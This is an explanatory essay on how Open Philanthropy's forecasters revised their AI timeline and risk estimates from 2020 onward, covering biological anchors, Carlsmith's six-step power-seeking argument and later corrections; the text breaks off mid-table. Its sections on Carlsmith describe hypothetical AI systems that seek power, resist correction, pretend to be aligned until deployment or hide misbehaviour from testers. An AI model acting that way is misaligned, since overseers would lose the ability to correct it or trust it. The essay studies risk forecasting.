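# Upward revisions of AI risk by Open Philanthropy's forecasters, and what they mean for moderate optimism

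## What was the moderate picture of AI risk in 2020 and 2021?

Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, is a foundation with roots in effective altruism, a movement that tries to find where money and effort do the most good. Around 2016 it began making grants to reduce the risks of advanced AI. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors*, an essay on the foundation's forecasting work, it had about $20 billion and probably the majority of the money in AI safety, so its staff's forecasts mattered to almost everyone in the small field. Three of them published forecasts in 2020 and 2021. Ajeya Cotra, a senior research analyst, estimated when AI would transform the world. Joe Carlsmith, a researcher, estimated the chance that AI would permanently take control away from humanity. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder and then co-chief executive, brought the foundation's research together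 for lay readers in a series of blog posts, *Most Important Century*.

Their writings estimated that transformative AI would arrive around the middle of the century, and that misaligned AI (AI that pursues aims its designers did not intend) had about a 5% chance of causing an existential catastrophe by 2070. All three later became more worried. This earlier view looks "moderate" or "optimistic" in hindsight, but they would not have chosen those words, because they were trying to raise concern. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, Carlsmith (2021) called the chance that people now alive would see humanity permanently lose control "disturbingly substantive".

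The reports came out of what the foundation called worldview investigations, long studies of the beliefs on which large grants depended. Karnofsky explains in his post *AI Timelines* that he and some colleagues suspected this could be the most important century in history, and wanted someone to find any fatal flaw in the idea before they acted on it. They talked to AI researchers and economists, but could not state the argument precisely enough for anyone to refute it. So they wrote the technical reports, then commissioned outside reviews of Cotra's work by machine learning researchers and of a companion report on growth by economists. The foundation never adopted the conclusions. Open Philanthropy's *Key Writings on AI Development From Our Staff* carries a notice that there is no "institutional view" and that programme staff often disagree.

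### Biological anchors

Cotra released her report as a draft in September 2020. In the accompanying post, *Draft report on AI timelines*, she asked readers not to share the report's main charts on social media because many of the numbers were still in flux. The report is about transformative AI, Karnofsky's 2016 term for AI that brings about a change at least as large as the agricultural or industrial revolution. Cotra defined this in economic terms, as AI that makes economic growth about ten times faster.

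Cotra's method, biological anchors, compares the computation needed to train a transformative AI system with the computation somebody could afford to buy. *Forecasting transformative AI*, Karnofsky's plain-language summary of her report, gives the figures. Cotra assumed a model about ten times the size of a human brain. Training it on the hardest human tasks, where each attempt takes days or months of thought, would have cost something like a million trillion dollars in 2021, far more than all the wealth in the world. In the projections, AI labs could eventually spend a trillion dollars or more, so the cost has to fall about a millionfold. Algorithmic progress, the yearly drop in the computation needed to reach a fixed level of performance, could contribute a factor of a thousand at most on one of Cotra's middle anchors. Cheaper hardware has to contribute the other factor of a thousand, which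 is about ten halvings in the price of computation. If the price halved every two and a half years, to take an illustrative rate, ten halvings would take 25 years and training would become affordable in the mid-2040s.

Cotra did this with a spread of guesses for every input, so her result is a probability for each year instead of a single date. The widest spread by far was in the computation needed. Nobody knows that number, and she guessed at it from biology in several ways. A human lifetime gives one anchor, on the idea that a machine might learn with about as much computation as a brain uses in growing up. Other anchors take the size of the brain and vary the length of the tasks in training, or take the size of the genome. The largest, evolution, assumes as many computations as all the animals in history have performed, which Karnofsky thought very conservative. A commenter on a later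 post by Eliezer Yudkowsky, the best-known advocate of the view that advanced AI will probably kill everyone, copied out the central assumptions for the other five. The post is *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs*, and the figures look like this, with computation in single arithmetic operations:

| Anchor | Median need with 2020 methods | Need halves every | Median need by 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
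| Human lifetime | 10²⁸ | 3.5 years | 10²⁶ |
| Brain-sized network, short tasks | 10³¹ | 3 years | 3 × 10²⁹ |
| Genome | 3 × 10³³ | 3 years | 3 × 10³⁰ |
| Brain-sized network, medium tasks | 3 × 10³⁴ | 2 years | 3 × 10³¹ |
| Brain-sized network, long tasks | 10³⁸ | 2 years | 10³⁴ |

The top and bottom rows differ by a factor of ten billion, even with 2020 methods. Cotra spread 90% of her probability across the anchors and, as Epoch AI's *Grokking Bioanchors* explains, reserved the other 10% for the possibility that all of them are much too low. The brain-sized networks mostly determined the combined result.

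That result was a roughly 15% probability of transformative AI by 2036, with a median arrival date of about 2050. Cotra (2022), in *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines*, recalled that these numbers were close to her overall view at the time, although her private estimates varied a good deal. Karnofsky summarized the same report slightly differently, giving probabilities of more than 10% by 2036, about 50% by 2055 and about 80% by 2100.

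Reviewers criticized the treatment of task length most. If a long task breaks down into short ones, as an essay breaks down into sentences, then a model can learn the long task with little computing power by repeating the short one, and the bottom row of the table is far too high. Some reviewers thought nearly all the important tasks were of this kind. Karnofsky agreed that the report erred on the cautious side here. He added that transformative AI could also come sooner if less advanced AI earned enough money, or made computing cheap enough, to fund its development early. It could come later because the method assumes that computing power is the bottleneck, and a lab with unlimited computing power might still have no way to give a model millions of tries at running a scientific research project. Cotra expected the framework to overestimate the chance of transformative AI within the next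 few years and to underestimate the chance by dates more than fifty years away.

### Carlsmith's six steps

Cotra's report dealt only with dates. At the start of 2021, she said in *AMA*, a question-and-answer session, that she was still trying to think through how AI might do catastrophic harm. Carlsmith took up that question in a report he made public in April 2021.

Carlsmith considered only what he called APS systems, which have advanced capabilities, planning and strategic awareness. Advanced capabilities means that the system beats the best humans at some tasks that confer real power, such as scientific research, hacking, persuasion or military strategy. Planning means that it uses a model of the world to choose actions in pursuit of an objective. Strategic awareness means that this model is good enough to represent the effects of gaining power over people or of being switched off. Carlsmith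 worried that, because almost any objective is easier to reach with more power, such a system with a faulty objective would have a reason to take power and resist correction. A plane crash does its damage and stops, but this kind of system would work against the people trying to repair the damage.

The argument has six steps. The credence (subjective probability) for each step is conditional on all the earlier steps holding, so multiplying the credences gives the probability that all six hold.

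| By 2070 | Carlsmith's credence | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| Building APS systems becomes possible and affordable | 65% | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| Systems that never seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than systems that do, but look attractive to deploy | 40% | 20.8% |
| Some deployed systems seek power in ways that do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 13.5% |
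| The problem grows until nearly all of humanity is permanently disempowered | 40% | 5.4% |
| This amounts to an existential catastrophe, a drastic loss in the value of humanity's possible futures | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith's 65% estimate that AI systems capable of advanced planning would be feasible by 2070 drew on Open Philanthropy's own investigations, including Cotra's, and is close to her model's figure of a little over 65% by the same year. An error in her dates would therefore carry over into his risk estimate. He left a 20% chance that there would not be strong incentives to build such systems, because collections of narrow, specialised systems might do the work that people expect to require a planner.

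Carlsmith gave several reasons for his 40% on alignment. He thought it very hard to build a system that would never seek power under any circumstances. But a system only has to behave on the inputs it will actually meet, with the capabilities people actually let it have, and that might be much easier. Training hard against visible power-seeking could help a lot. He also doubted that dangerous systems would often look safe enough to deploy. The best-known way this could happen is that a system pretends to be aligned until it is deployed. He considered this possible, but a rather specific behaviour that testers would be watching for.

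Given failure at that point, he saw a 65% chance of damage on the scale of a trillion dollars, which he compared to six Hurricane Katrinas. He reasoned that many actors with different levels of caution would be using these systems, and that those who held back would lose ground. Later critics accuse him of complacency, but his estimates up to this step multiply to more than a one-in-eight chance that AI would do damage on that scale, through unintended power-seeking, within fifty years. The total falls to 5% mostly because he thought humanity would more likely than not contain the problem even then.

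Carlsmith held his estimate of about 5% loosely. Putting low-end and high-end values into every step moved the answer between about 1% and about 40%, and his own central estimate varied between 1% and 10% depending on his mood. He would have added a percentage point or two for catastrophes that skip one of the steps. Multi-step arguments like his also tend to give estimates that are too low. People hesitate to assign very high probabilities to anything, so each extra step lowers the total, and they find it difficult to imagine how the later steps would look if the earlier ones had come true. Yudkowsky, who calls this the multiple stage fallacy, later accused Carlsmith of it. Carlsmith had anticipated the objection and tried the argument with three steps instead of six, at 65%, 35% and 20%, which again gave about 5%. This is weak reassurance because he already knew his first answer, and he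 said himself that the exercise probably did little to remove the bias.

Some of Carlsmith's colleagues were more worried than he was. In the discussion under Yudkowsky's post, one commenter, who had worked at a research centre funded by Open Philanthropy, agreed that a median timeline of thirty years and a 10% risk of ruin fairly summarised the organisation's views around 2020. Another remembered finding Carlsmith's paper "silly at the time" and believed that most people there who made grants on AI risk had higher estimates. These recollections date from years later, when it had become more comfortable to have held a high estimate. Still, they suggest that the published number came from one of the less worried people at the organisation.

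### Karnofsky's dates

Karnofsky's series reduced many judgements about timing to a few numbers, as Carlsmith's table did for risk. He estimated a more than 10% chance that transformative AI would arrive by 2036, about 50% by 2060 and about two-thirds by 2100. His working definition was narrower than Cotra's. It covered AI that can automate essentially all the human activities that advance science and technology, which he reasoned would lead to explosive growth.

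He found biological anchors the most informative of several methods. A survey of AI researchers implied about a 20% chance of such AI by 2036, 50% by 2060 and 70% by 2100. Tom Davidson, also at Open Philanthropy, had made a forecast based only on how long people had been trying to build it, and with how many researchers and how much computing power. His central estimates were much lower, at 8%, 13% and 20% for the same years. A projection from the long history of economic growth pointed to explosive growth beginning between 2043 and 2065.

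Karnofsky's final figures are a little later than those of biological anchors, and he said this was partly deliberate. He thought that report was more likely to be too conservative than too aggressive, but he preferred to err on the conservative side when making such large claims.

He was much less definite about misalignment. His two posts on dates give no probability of catastrophe, and the summary in *Most Important Century*, Cold Takes' collected edition of the series, refers readers to a guest post on why alignment could be hard with modern methods and why the consequences could be catastrophic. A recurring diagram shows a world of misaligned AI as one of several possible outcomes, alongside a stable civilisation spread across the galaxy. The series argued that the stakes were enormous but gave no probability for the bad outcome, so the 5% estimate is Carlsmith's alone.

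### The six premises

The moderate picture rested on six premises: a long time before transformative AI, gradual progress toward it, tractable alignment, visible warnings, a corrective response to those warnings, and help from AI in safety research. This list is a reconstruction, and none of the three authors held all six premises in this form.

Cotra, Karnofsky and Carlsmith all thought advanced AI was probably decades away. Cotra's median estimate was thirty years out and Karnofsky's was nearly forty. Carlsmith cited the available time in his assessment of alignment, noting that fifty years is a long time to make progress. None of them relied entirely on having that long. Karnofsky argued for acting immediately because he saw at least a 10% chance that advanced AI would arrive before 2036.

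The texts support the premise of gradual progress less than later debate would suggest. Biological anchors extrapolates smooth trends in prices, spending and algorithms, but a smooth probability curve over dates does not show how abruptly abilities will rise when transformative AI arrives. Carlsmith treated the speed of the transition as an open question and said that serious risk did not depend on a fast one. But his optimism depended partly on speed, because he thought containment was most likely "in slower take-off scenarios". Ben Garfinkel, a researcher whom Carlsmith quotes in a footnote, stated the premise most plainly: if progress is gradual, people should notice a real problem well before it becomes catastrophic. Karnofsky did not share that confidence. In an email that the economist Tyler Cowen published on Marginal Revolution in March 2022 (*Holden Karnofsky emails me on transformative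 AI*), he called a very fast transition plausible and compared the moment to early January 2020, before most people had noticed COVID.

Carlsmith put about 60% on the premise that alignment is tractable, since he gave a 40% chance that it isn't. Karnofsky did not take as definite a position, and the guest post in his series leaned toward alignment being hard.

Carlsmith also expected visible warnings. Weaker systems are easier to catch and worse at judging when they will be caught, so alignment failures should appear first in systems that people can still switch off. He expected "a good number" of such episodes before any failure on the trillion-dollar scale. But he warned that training a system not to lie may teach it to avoid lies that people can detect, and that a more capable system will misbehave less in front of its testers whether or not anyone has repaired its aims. If visible failures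 stopped, outside observers could not tell whether alignment had succeeded or systems were hiding their misbehavior.

He was both hopeful and nervous about the corrective response to a serious incident. He could imagine recalls, new laws, international agreements, and even worldwide bans. Nuclear accidents had set back nuclear power in America, and countries had held off from human cloning. But scientists first calculated the greenhouse effect in 1896 and reached something like consensus in the 1980s, and emissions were still an unsolved problem more than thirty years later. He leaned hopeful, giving a 60% chance that even if AI caused a trillion dollars of damage, the harm would stop short of disempowering humanity.

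Of the six premises, the original documents give the least support to the one that AI will help with safety research, which hardly appears in that form in 2021. Carlsmith wrote about defence. He supposed that AI without the dangerous combination of properties, or AI that people had managed to align, would help to detect and contain the systems that went wrong. Karnofsky came closer to the premise in 2022, in a piece on his hopes for alignment, where he suggested using some AI systems to criticise, supervise and even rewrite others.

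Karnofsky described, with some sympathy, outright sceptics who thought the subject too wild to act on until hundreds or thousands of experts had reached a consensus about it, and then answered them. Yudkowsky, who thinks ruin is the default outcome, compares people who gave a 10% chance of transformative AI by 2036 to a man in an expensive suit on a ship that has already hit the iceberg, telling the passengers that his analysis allows a 10% chance of sinking as early as next week.

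## Why did Ajeya Cotra move her median from 2050 to 2040?

Cotra posted her update in August 2022, about two years after finishing most of the work on biological anchors. She called the post a catalogue of fairly gradual changes in her thinking, and wrote it partly because people had asked for her current view. The table compares her new dates with the old ones.

| Chance that transformative AI has arrived | Year, as of 2020 | Year, as of 2022 |
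|---|---|---|
| 10% | about 2032 | about 2026 |
| 15% | 2036 | 2030 |
| 35% | no figure | 2036 |
| 50% | 2050 | 2040 |
| 60% | about 2064 | 2050 |

Cotra measured the change as a ratio of odds. In 2020 she gave transformative AI a 15% chance of arriving by 2036, which is odds of about 0.18 (0.15/0.85). In 2022 she gave it 35%, which is odds of about 0.54 (0.35/0.65), or 3.05 times as high. Under Bayes' rule, the formula for how far a forecaster should move when she learns something, this means that what Cotra learned and worked out in those two years was about three times as likely if transformative AI comes by 2036 as if it doesn't. The same calculation for 2050 gives a ratio of only 1.5, so her reasons were mostly about whether transformative AI could come early, and much less about whether it would come by the middle of the century.

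Readers found the shape of the new curve odd, since it gave 10% to the years before 2026, only 5% to the next four years, and then 20% to the six after that. Cotra agreed that 10% by 2026 looked a bit high and was tempted to move the date to 2027 or 2028, though she added that such intuitions could change from day to day. Others asked why the chance per year fell from almost 4% before 2040 to 1% afterward. She answered that companies could raise their spending quickly in 2022 because they were starting low. If the boom ran for another twenty years without producing transformative AI, they would already be spending tens of billions of dollars on training and would struggle to keep increasing that amount, so each extra year would add less probability. Her critics accepted that spending would slow at some point but doubted that anyone could know it would happen around 2040. Cotra's dates also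 don't account for wars, laws and other outside events that might halt AI research, which she had never tried to model.

### A lower bar for transformative AI

Cotra listed her reasons for shorter timelines roughly in order of importance. The first was that she now thought transformative AI needed fewer abilities than she had assumed. In 2020 she had pictured a model that could do almost anything a remote worker can do, especially scientific research. Such a model would amount to a vast number of extra scientists, and technology would advance explosively. By 2022 she thought automating most machine learning research and engineering would be enough, because it would speed up AI research and soon lead to models that could automate the other sciences.

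In her simplified example, the field needs ten more years of work to build an AI scientist. If AI that can do machine learning research arrives first and makes the field ten times faster, that work takes one year.

This is closest to a changed definition, because Cotra lowered the abilities that the first decisive system would need, although she still had the same end point in mind. The change also assumes that human labour is the main limit on AI research, which one commenter disputed. The commenter argued that the best results on MATH, a set of competition problems, and MMLU, a broad exam of academic knowledge, had come from combining simple and mostly unoriginal techniques with enormous amounts of computing, so automated researchers would still have to wait for the computers. Another commenter accepted that AI could search through small adjustments to model designs and training methods,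 but saw no reason to expect these to produce a gain of ten times or more. Cotra had no measurements to answer them with. She thought the coding models of 2022 could automate parts of a researcher's work "a little bit" and expected later ones to take over more and more of it.

Cotra also stopped thinking that the first transformative model would have to be a fast learner. In biological anchors, the computation needed for training depends heavily on the length of the training tasks, which she called the effective horizon. As *A comment on Ajeya Cotra's draft report on AI timelines* explains, a longer horizon means more computation for each meaningful data point. Cotra's median in 2020 was several hours of thinking per data point, at roughly human speed. She had set it that high largely because of meta-learning, or training a model to be good at learning. To teach a model how to master an unfamiliar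 video game or a new branch of mathematics, developers would have to put it through many long, complete learning projects.

One reason was that Cotra no longer thought meta-learning necessary, though by 2022 she had seen little evidence that it had become easier to achieve. People pointed to language models that pick up a pattern from two or three examples, such as translating sentences into French, but a bilingual person would also see at once what the examples were for, so the task involves hardly any learning. They also pointed to EfficientZero, which learned video games from a few hours of play, but it needed a couple of hours to learn facts that a person sees within a minute, such as that the paddle moves left and right. One reader objected that the person has already spent years watching things move left and right. A model can speed up AI research without meta-learning by working through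 short tasks that resemble its training data, and programming is unusually suitable for this. There is an enormous amount of public code, companies have more of their own, and most of the reasoning behind a program is visible in the program, whereas much of the thinking behind a biology experiment never reaches the published paper. This reason adds no independent evidence, because it follows from lowering the bar to a model that speeds up AI research.

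A related change was to add a "GPT-N" anchor, the hypothesis that scaling up language models to about the size of a brain would be enough for transformative AI. The original short-horizon anchor ranged from one second to a thousand seconds of thinking per data point, with 32 seconds as the typical value. Ordinary language models are at about one second, so the new anchor reduces the computation needed by a factor of about thirty. Cotra had thought of this possibility in 2020 but found it less salient. Two years later she corrected the model by giving it explicit weight, a change the lower bar made more attractive.

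### Corrections to the model, and news from the world

In 2020, Cotra had projected better algorithms, cheaper hardware and higher spending as simple trends, without giving them much thought. But research speeds up when people put more money into it. If early AI products earn a lot, companies will spend more on chips and research than past trends imply, and progress will also be faster than those trends. If AI systems do some of the research themselves, the effective workforce can grow faster than any lab could hire. Cotra had mentioned modeling these effects as a possible improvement in 2020, and she now counted their absence from her model as a reason to shorten her timeline.

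She also found that she had underestimated how much computation a dollar bought in 2020 by a factor of a little over nine, the product of three separate corrections of 2.5, 2.5 and 1.5. She still expected the amount of computation per dollar to double about every two and a half years. This was a plain modelling error, and it is surprising to find a nearly tenfold mistake at the bottom of her list. But if the effective computation available for training grows by a factor of 3.6 a year, the rate that later analysts attribute to her model, correcting the mistake brings the date forward by less than two years. Unlike a mistake in the growth rate, whose effect increases every year, a mistake in the starting point moves the date by a fixed amount.

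Only two of Cotra's reasons came from new developments in AI. In 2020 she had given an 80% chance that scaling up existing methods would work with a large but affordable amount of computation. Deep learning could have stalled over the next two years but kept improving, which made her modestly more confident. Progress on several benchmarks had also been faster than forecasters predicted. She was unsure how much this should change her view, because a method that starts from the size of brains gives little guidance about what a model should be able to do in a particular year. She compared the problem to asking how well a mouse would write code if someone had bred it for that over millennia. She thought it possible that this update should have been larger.

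Cotra listed seven reasons for the change. The first two concern what the first transformative system must be able to do, the fifth and sixth are benchmark results and continued scaling, and the other three adjust her model. She said the changes came mostly from thinking and talking to people, and much less from events. She thanked the researcher Carl Shulman in three of the first four reasons. That doesn't make the reasons bad, since a forecaster should fix flaws she finds in her model. But her timeline would have become much shorter even if nobody had trained a new AI system in the two years between her forecasts. She also worried about biases pulling her in both directions.

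### What still pointed the other way

Cotra also listed some updates toward longer timelines, but she thought they were much weaker. One came from DeepMind's work on a language model called Chinchilla. In her report, she had assumed that the training data a model needs grows as the number of its parameters (the adjustable values inside it) raised to the power 0.8. The Chinchilla work showed that data should grow in direct proportion to parameters to make the most efficient use of computation. A model the size of a brain would therefore need more data than she had thought, and more computation to process it.

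Several readers thought this update went in the wrong direction. Engineers had just learned how to get better models for the same money, and the old method still worked. The result lengthens the forecast only if developers fix the model's size in advance. If they aim for a level of performance instead, they can reach it with a smaller model and more data, and the date moves closer. The readers had the better argument, because nobody building an AI system has to match the number of connections in a brain. A more practical worry was that the data might run out. One commenter cited an estimate of about 3.2 trillion tokens of public text (a token is a word or part of a word), while Cotra's median model would need 22 trillion data points. Others expected video, audio and human feedback to fill some of the gap, and thought researchers had only started to look for ways to use data more efficiently.

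Cotra was also surprised that companies had not done more to sell language models. She had expected personal assistants that write emails and do simple shopping, and coding assistants that people found more exciting than Codex, OpenAI's programming model at the time. Their absence suggested the models were less impressive than they looked, or that it was harder than she thought to turn their abilities into economic value. OpenAI released ChatGPT about four months later, and this reason for a longer timeline soon disappeared.

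Cotra rejected some claims that often went along with short timelines. She didn't expect researchers to stumble on a "deep core of intelligence" that would suddenly make AI systems far more general. When a reader asked whether the ability to automate AI research was such a core, she said she expected coding models to take over a growing share of the work, perhaps quickly, but with no single moment of sudden change. She gave about a 15% chance that someone would train transformative AI for less than $10 billion, and a similar chance that its developer would be a company worth less than 2% as much as the biggest technology firms, though she thought a small lab might well grow into a very large one first. She also disagreed that the world was about to pass a point of no return on AI risk. She thought changing course would become steadily harder, but that some drastic options, such as shutting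 down data centres, would remain open very late.

### The mistake in the growth rate

The 2020 forecast was late because it underestimated how fast effective computation would grow, which became clear only with better data. This error was larger than the tenfold hardware mistake, which did not make the forecast late.

In 2023, Cotra's colleague Tom Davidson published the first full model of how AI progress feeds back into spending and research. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) describes Davidson's model as using Cotra's method to estimate how much computation is needed, then adding the effect of AI that automates AI research. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds*, training GPT-4 took about 10²⁴ operations, the median requirement for human-level AI in biological anchors was about 10³⁵, and the requirement for AI that can do 20% of human jobs must lie somewhere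 in between. Davidson's best guess was that AI that can do all cognitive tasks takes about 10,000 times more effective computation than AI that can readily do 20% of them, weighted by economic value. In his model, spending and research both speed up as AI crosses that gap, which moved the median from 2053 to 2043.

It still wasn't enough to explain what had happened. Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, went back over the forecast in February 2026, in Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*. He pointed out that even 2043 had come to feel late, and that AI had hardly begun to speed up its own development. His explanation comes from a report card on Davidson's model that John Crox published in 2025, using Epoch AI's measurements of what had really happened since 2020. Alexander gives these yearly growth rates:

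| | Assumed by Cotra and Davidson | Measured by Epoch AI |
|---|---|---|
| Computation used in the largest training runs | about 2.8x (by division) | 3.6x |
| Algorithmic progress | 1.3x | 3.0x |
| Effective computation | 3.6x | 10.7x |

Effective computation is the product of the other two rows. The number 3.6 appears twice by coincidence. Over five years, growth of 3.6 times a year multiplies effective computation by about 600, and growth of 10.7 times a year multiplies it by about 140,000.

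Cotra and Davidson had come close on spending and on the price of computing, which is impressive given how strange the data centre boom would have sounded in 2020. They had ignored that companies were also training their models for longer. But about three quarters of the gap, on a logarithmic scale, came from algorithmic progress.

Cotra's estimate of algorithmic progress was low partly because of the evidence available. She admitted in the report that she had spent less time on this than on any other main input. She relied mainly on Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown, who had rebuilt well-known image recognition models from 2012 to 2019 and trained each one until it matched AlexNet, the breakthrough model of 2012. The 2019 model needed about 44 times less computation than AlexNet, which means the requirement halved about every 16 months. Cotra then assumed a slower rate, reasoning that large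 groups of researchers could aim directly at a clear target like image recognition, but nobody could yet do that for transformative AI.

Her reasoning was backwards. Later research found that the apparent speed of algorithmic progress can differ by a factor of ten between tasks, and that progress is slow on easy tasks, where researchers have already found most of the savings. Matching AlexNet was an easy task by 2020, while training the most capable AI models is a hard one with much more left to improve. The 3.0x figure is also less reliable than it looks, because it too depends on the task measured.

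Cotra's estimate would still have been too low if she had used Hernandez and Brown's figure unadjusted. A halving every 16 months means progress of about 1.7 times a year. Together with her other assumptions, that gives growth in effective computation of about 4.7 times a year, less than half of what Epoch AI measured. So roughly a third of the error on algorithms came from Cotra's own adjustment and two thirds from the study she started with. Alexander defended her on these grounds, since in his view she had no better study to use. That is a little generous, because Hernandez and Brown had also found faster rates for some Transformers, the type of model behind modern chatbots, and for some systems that learn by trial and error. This gave her a reason to adjust upward as well as downward.

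None of the reasons in the 2022 update corrects this mistake. Cotra's point that progress draws in more spending and research would have raised the rate in future years, but it did not change the estimate for 2020. A reader asked under the post whether she still assumed that algorithms took two and a half years to double in efficiency, having heard from Jaime Sevilla, the head of Epoch AI, that newer data suggested one year. Cotra moved her median ten years in the right direction, but by her own account mostly for other reasons.

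Crox put Epoch AI's numbers into Davidson's model and got a date of about 2030. A separate update of the model, posted on the forum LessWrong, arrived at a similar date after two changes. It used growth of about 12 times a year, and it cut the computation needed from 10³⁶ operations to about 10³² because AI could already help with a few percent of AI research tasks. In its central scenario AI automated the whole economy in 2027 or 2028, and in its cautious scenario in 2035. Both results use Epoch AI's data, so their agreement is less reassuring than it might seem. Alexander also noted that 2030 "matches the current vibes", but forecasters in 2026 were looking at the same trends, and nobody has yet built the AI in question. The report card tests only the model's inputs, so it is still an open question whether 10³⁵ operations is anywhere near the right target.

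### How much credit should the method get?

Alexander thought the history reflected rather well on Cotra. AI had improved because of more computation, as she expected, and progress had been smooth enough to measure. Her range of anchors, which critics had found absurd, made surprisingly little difference. The highest and lowest anchors cancel out, and keeping only the most plausible one, a brain-sized model with a horizon of hours or days, barely changes the forecast. One badly wrong number was enough to spoil her result.

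He thought that test results had ruled out the shortest horizon, because AI could already do most tasks that take a person seconds and was approaching tasks that take a day. This confuses the length of a task with Cotra's horizon, which concerns how much computation goes into each data point during training. A model trained on short examples might still manage long tasks. The tests do show that being able to do short tasks was not enough to transform the economy.

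Some early critics were at least partly right. Marius Hobbhahn, of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, had two more years of data than Cotra and guessed that algorithmic progress would be faster than she had assumed. He also noticed that she had used single values for the speed of algorithmic progress and the fall in computing prices, where she should have used ranges. This made the model overconfident, and it gave less than a 10% chance to a timeline as short as the median forecast of 2026. The blogger Nostalgebraist had argued that the model looked complicated but really depended on one or two inputs. He was right about that but wrong about the main input, which he thought was Moore's law, the long decline in the price of computing. He mentioned algorithmic progress almost as an aside.

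Eliezer Yudkowsky had rejected the method and argued that transformative AI would probably arrive sooner, because either existing methods would work quickly or people would work hard to find better ones before 2050. Alexander conceded that this argument was sound, even though no new paradigm had appeared.

Someone who replied to Alexander on LessWrong was more critical of the method. They argued that multiplying several guesses often gives a useful rough estimate because the errors tend to cancel. With five guesses each wrong by a factor of two, the answer will typically be wrong by less than a factor of five. But this only works if each guess has some connection to the truth. More than 90% of the computation in Cotra's evolution anchor comes from nematodes, which are tiny worms. A process that produces a number like that and leaves it in should make readers doubt its other numbers too, even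 if an absurdly high guess cancels out an absurdly low one.

The critic also thought Alexander had missed a real change of paradigm. Since 2024, AI companies had improved their models by letting them use much more computation to answer a question, as well as through training. Each earlier GPT model had used about a hundred times as much training computation as the one before it. GPT-5 probably used no more than about ten times as much as GPT-4, yet AI had progressed faster than before. Cotra's model did not track this change. Alexander had seen it too, but thought it too small to matter across twelve factors of ten. A commenter on the reply agreed with him, estimating that the new technique had provided about two years of progress almost for free but would soon cost more than hiring people. GPT-5 is also only one model, and the industry's largest training runs had kept growing, according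 to Epoch AI's data. The critic will have been right about Cotra's method if the gains from computation at answer time continue for many years, but if those gains run out, they do little to undermine the method.

The strongest evidence against the method is how easily it gives different answers. One forecaster recalled changing each input in Cotra's spreadsheet to a value that seemed more correct, around the time it came out, and getting a median of about 2030. A critic replied that if the same spreadsheet can give 2030 or 2050, the intuition must come first and the inputs afterwards. The forecaster said that playing with the model had changed the intuition. Older forecasts with similar methods also vary. AI Futures Project records that the roboticist Hans Moravec first predicted human-level AI in 2010 and later changed that to 2040, while Ray Kurzweil and Shane Legg, using the same idea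 in about 2000, each predicted the late 2020s. In 2026, Kurzweil and Legg's date looks better than Cotra's, though they did much less work to reach it. The method turns guesses about growth rates into a date, and it is most useful for showing which guess matters. In 2020, this should have led to much more work on algorithmic progress.

### Cotra's current timeline

Cotra has shortened her timeline again since 2022. In a later forum exchange, she said it was now roughly the same as another forecaster's, only a year or two slower, which puts her 25% mark at 2028 and her median at 2031 or 2032. A reader noted that her 2020 model had given about 5% by 2028, 9% by 2031 and 11% by 2032, so her probability for each date had risen about fivefold.

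The true change is smaller than that. The 2020 model calculated when someone could afford to train transformative AI, and a company would need more time to build it. The milestone in the later exchange is also substantially weaker than Cotra's 2020 definition of transformative AI, so its date will come earlier. Even so, the original model with corrected inputs would have given a median in roughly the early 2030s, which is about as far from her 2022 median as her 2022 median was from 2050.

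## Why did Joe Carlsmith more than double his estimate?

Carlsmith kept 2070 as his end date and more than doubled his probability of catastrophe, whereas Cotra revised her dates and did not estimate the size of the danger. The reason Carlsmith later gave has little to do with developments in AI.

In March 2022, eleven months after publishing the 5% estimate, Carlsmith summarised the report in a lecture for Harvard's effective altruism group. By then he was "at something above 10%", though he hadn't settled on an exact number. In May 2022 he added a note to *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* with the same estimate. The note gives no new credences for the six steps, and the text still contains the old ones.

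Carlsmith raised his published estimate from 5% to 10% before ChatGPT appeared in November 2022 and GPT-4 in March 2023, so neither can have caused the change. In an essay of May 2023, a year after he raised it, he described how people became worried about AI after trying GPT-4, and admitted that his own gut had reacted to the new models.

Carlsmith said at Harvard that he had become more worried "especially for premises two through five", which run from the incentives to build dangerous systems to the disempowerment of humanity. Shorter timelines were not his main reason, since premise one is the one about dates. None of the four credences had to rise far. Raising them from 80%, 40%, 65% and 40% to 95%, 47%, 77% and 47% brings the total to 10%.

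### The confidence he did not have

In the 2023 essay, Carlsmith explained that he had put 65% on dangerous AI systems arriving by 2070, so his 5% estimate implied about an 8% chance of catastrophe if they did arrive. Once such systems existed, he would therefore have to be about 92% sure that humanity would avoid catastrophe. On reflection, he didn't expect to feel that confident about a machine that beat people at science, strategy and persuasion, let alone billions of them. He expected to be very scared and thought the fear would be reasonable, so he concluded that 5% was too low.

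Carlsmith raised his estimate mainly because he noticed an inconsistency soon after publication, rather than because of new facts. He cites no experiment or new model. His report already contained every number he needed, and he even mentioned in it that the risk would be higher assuming advanced systems arrived. But he had never compared that higher risk with what he expected to believe once they arrived.

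The calculation is slightly rough because it leaves out his separate 80% probability that there would be strong incentives to build the systems. Someone facing such a system is probably in a world where those incentives exist, so the 2021 numbers imply a risk of about 10%. His complaint still holds, since "very scared" surely means more than 10%, but the gap was a little smaller than he calculated.

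Carlsmith attributed the gap between his two estimates to his gut feelings. He first heard about AI risk at a picnic in 2013, and laughed. Later the arguments convinced him intellectually, but he could not picture the danger. While working at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute in 2017 and 2018, he asked a colleague how to imagine AI killing everyone, and the colleague answered "whirling knives". For years he took his lack of fear as a sign that the arguments might be weaker than they looked. By 2023 he gave it less weight, because people are bad at feeling things that are distant and unfamiliar. Katja Grace, who studies AI forecasting, suggested to him the comparison of someone in 1935 calling the Second World War abstract.

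### What the reviewers made of 5%

Carlsmith did receive one new kind of information between his two estimates. Open Philanthropy had asked outside readers to review his report and give their own probabilities for each step. *Reviews of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* (Carlsmith, 2021), published that December, contains ten of these reviews. An economist wrote another but declined to make it public. In the table, the fourth column is the third divided by the second, a calculation Carlsmith later did with his own figures.

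| Reviewer | APS systems feasible by 2070 | Catastrophe by 2070 | Implied risk if feasible | A main reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leopold Aschenbrenner | 25% | 0.5% | 2% | Rival powers and other AI would keep rogue systems in check |
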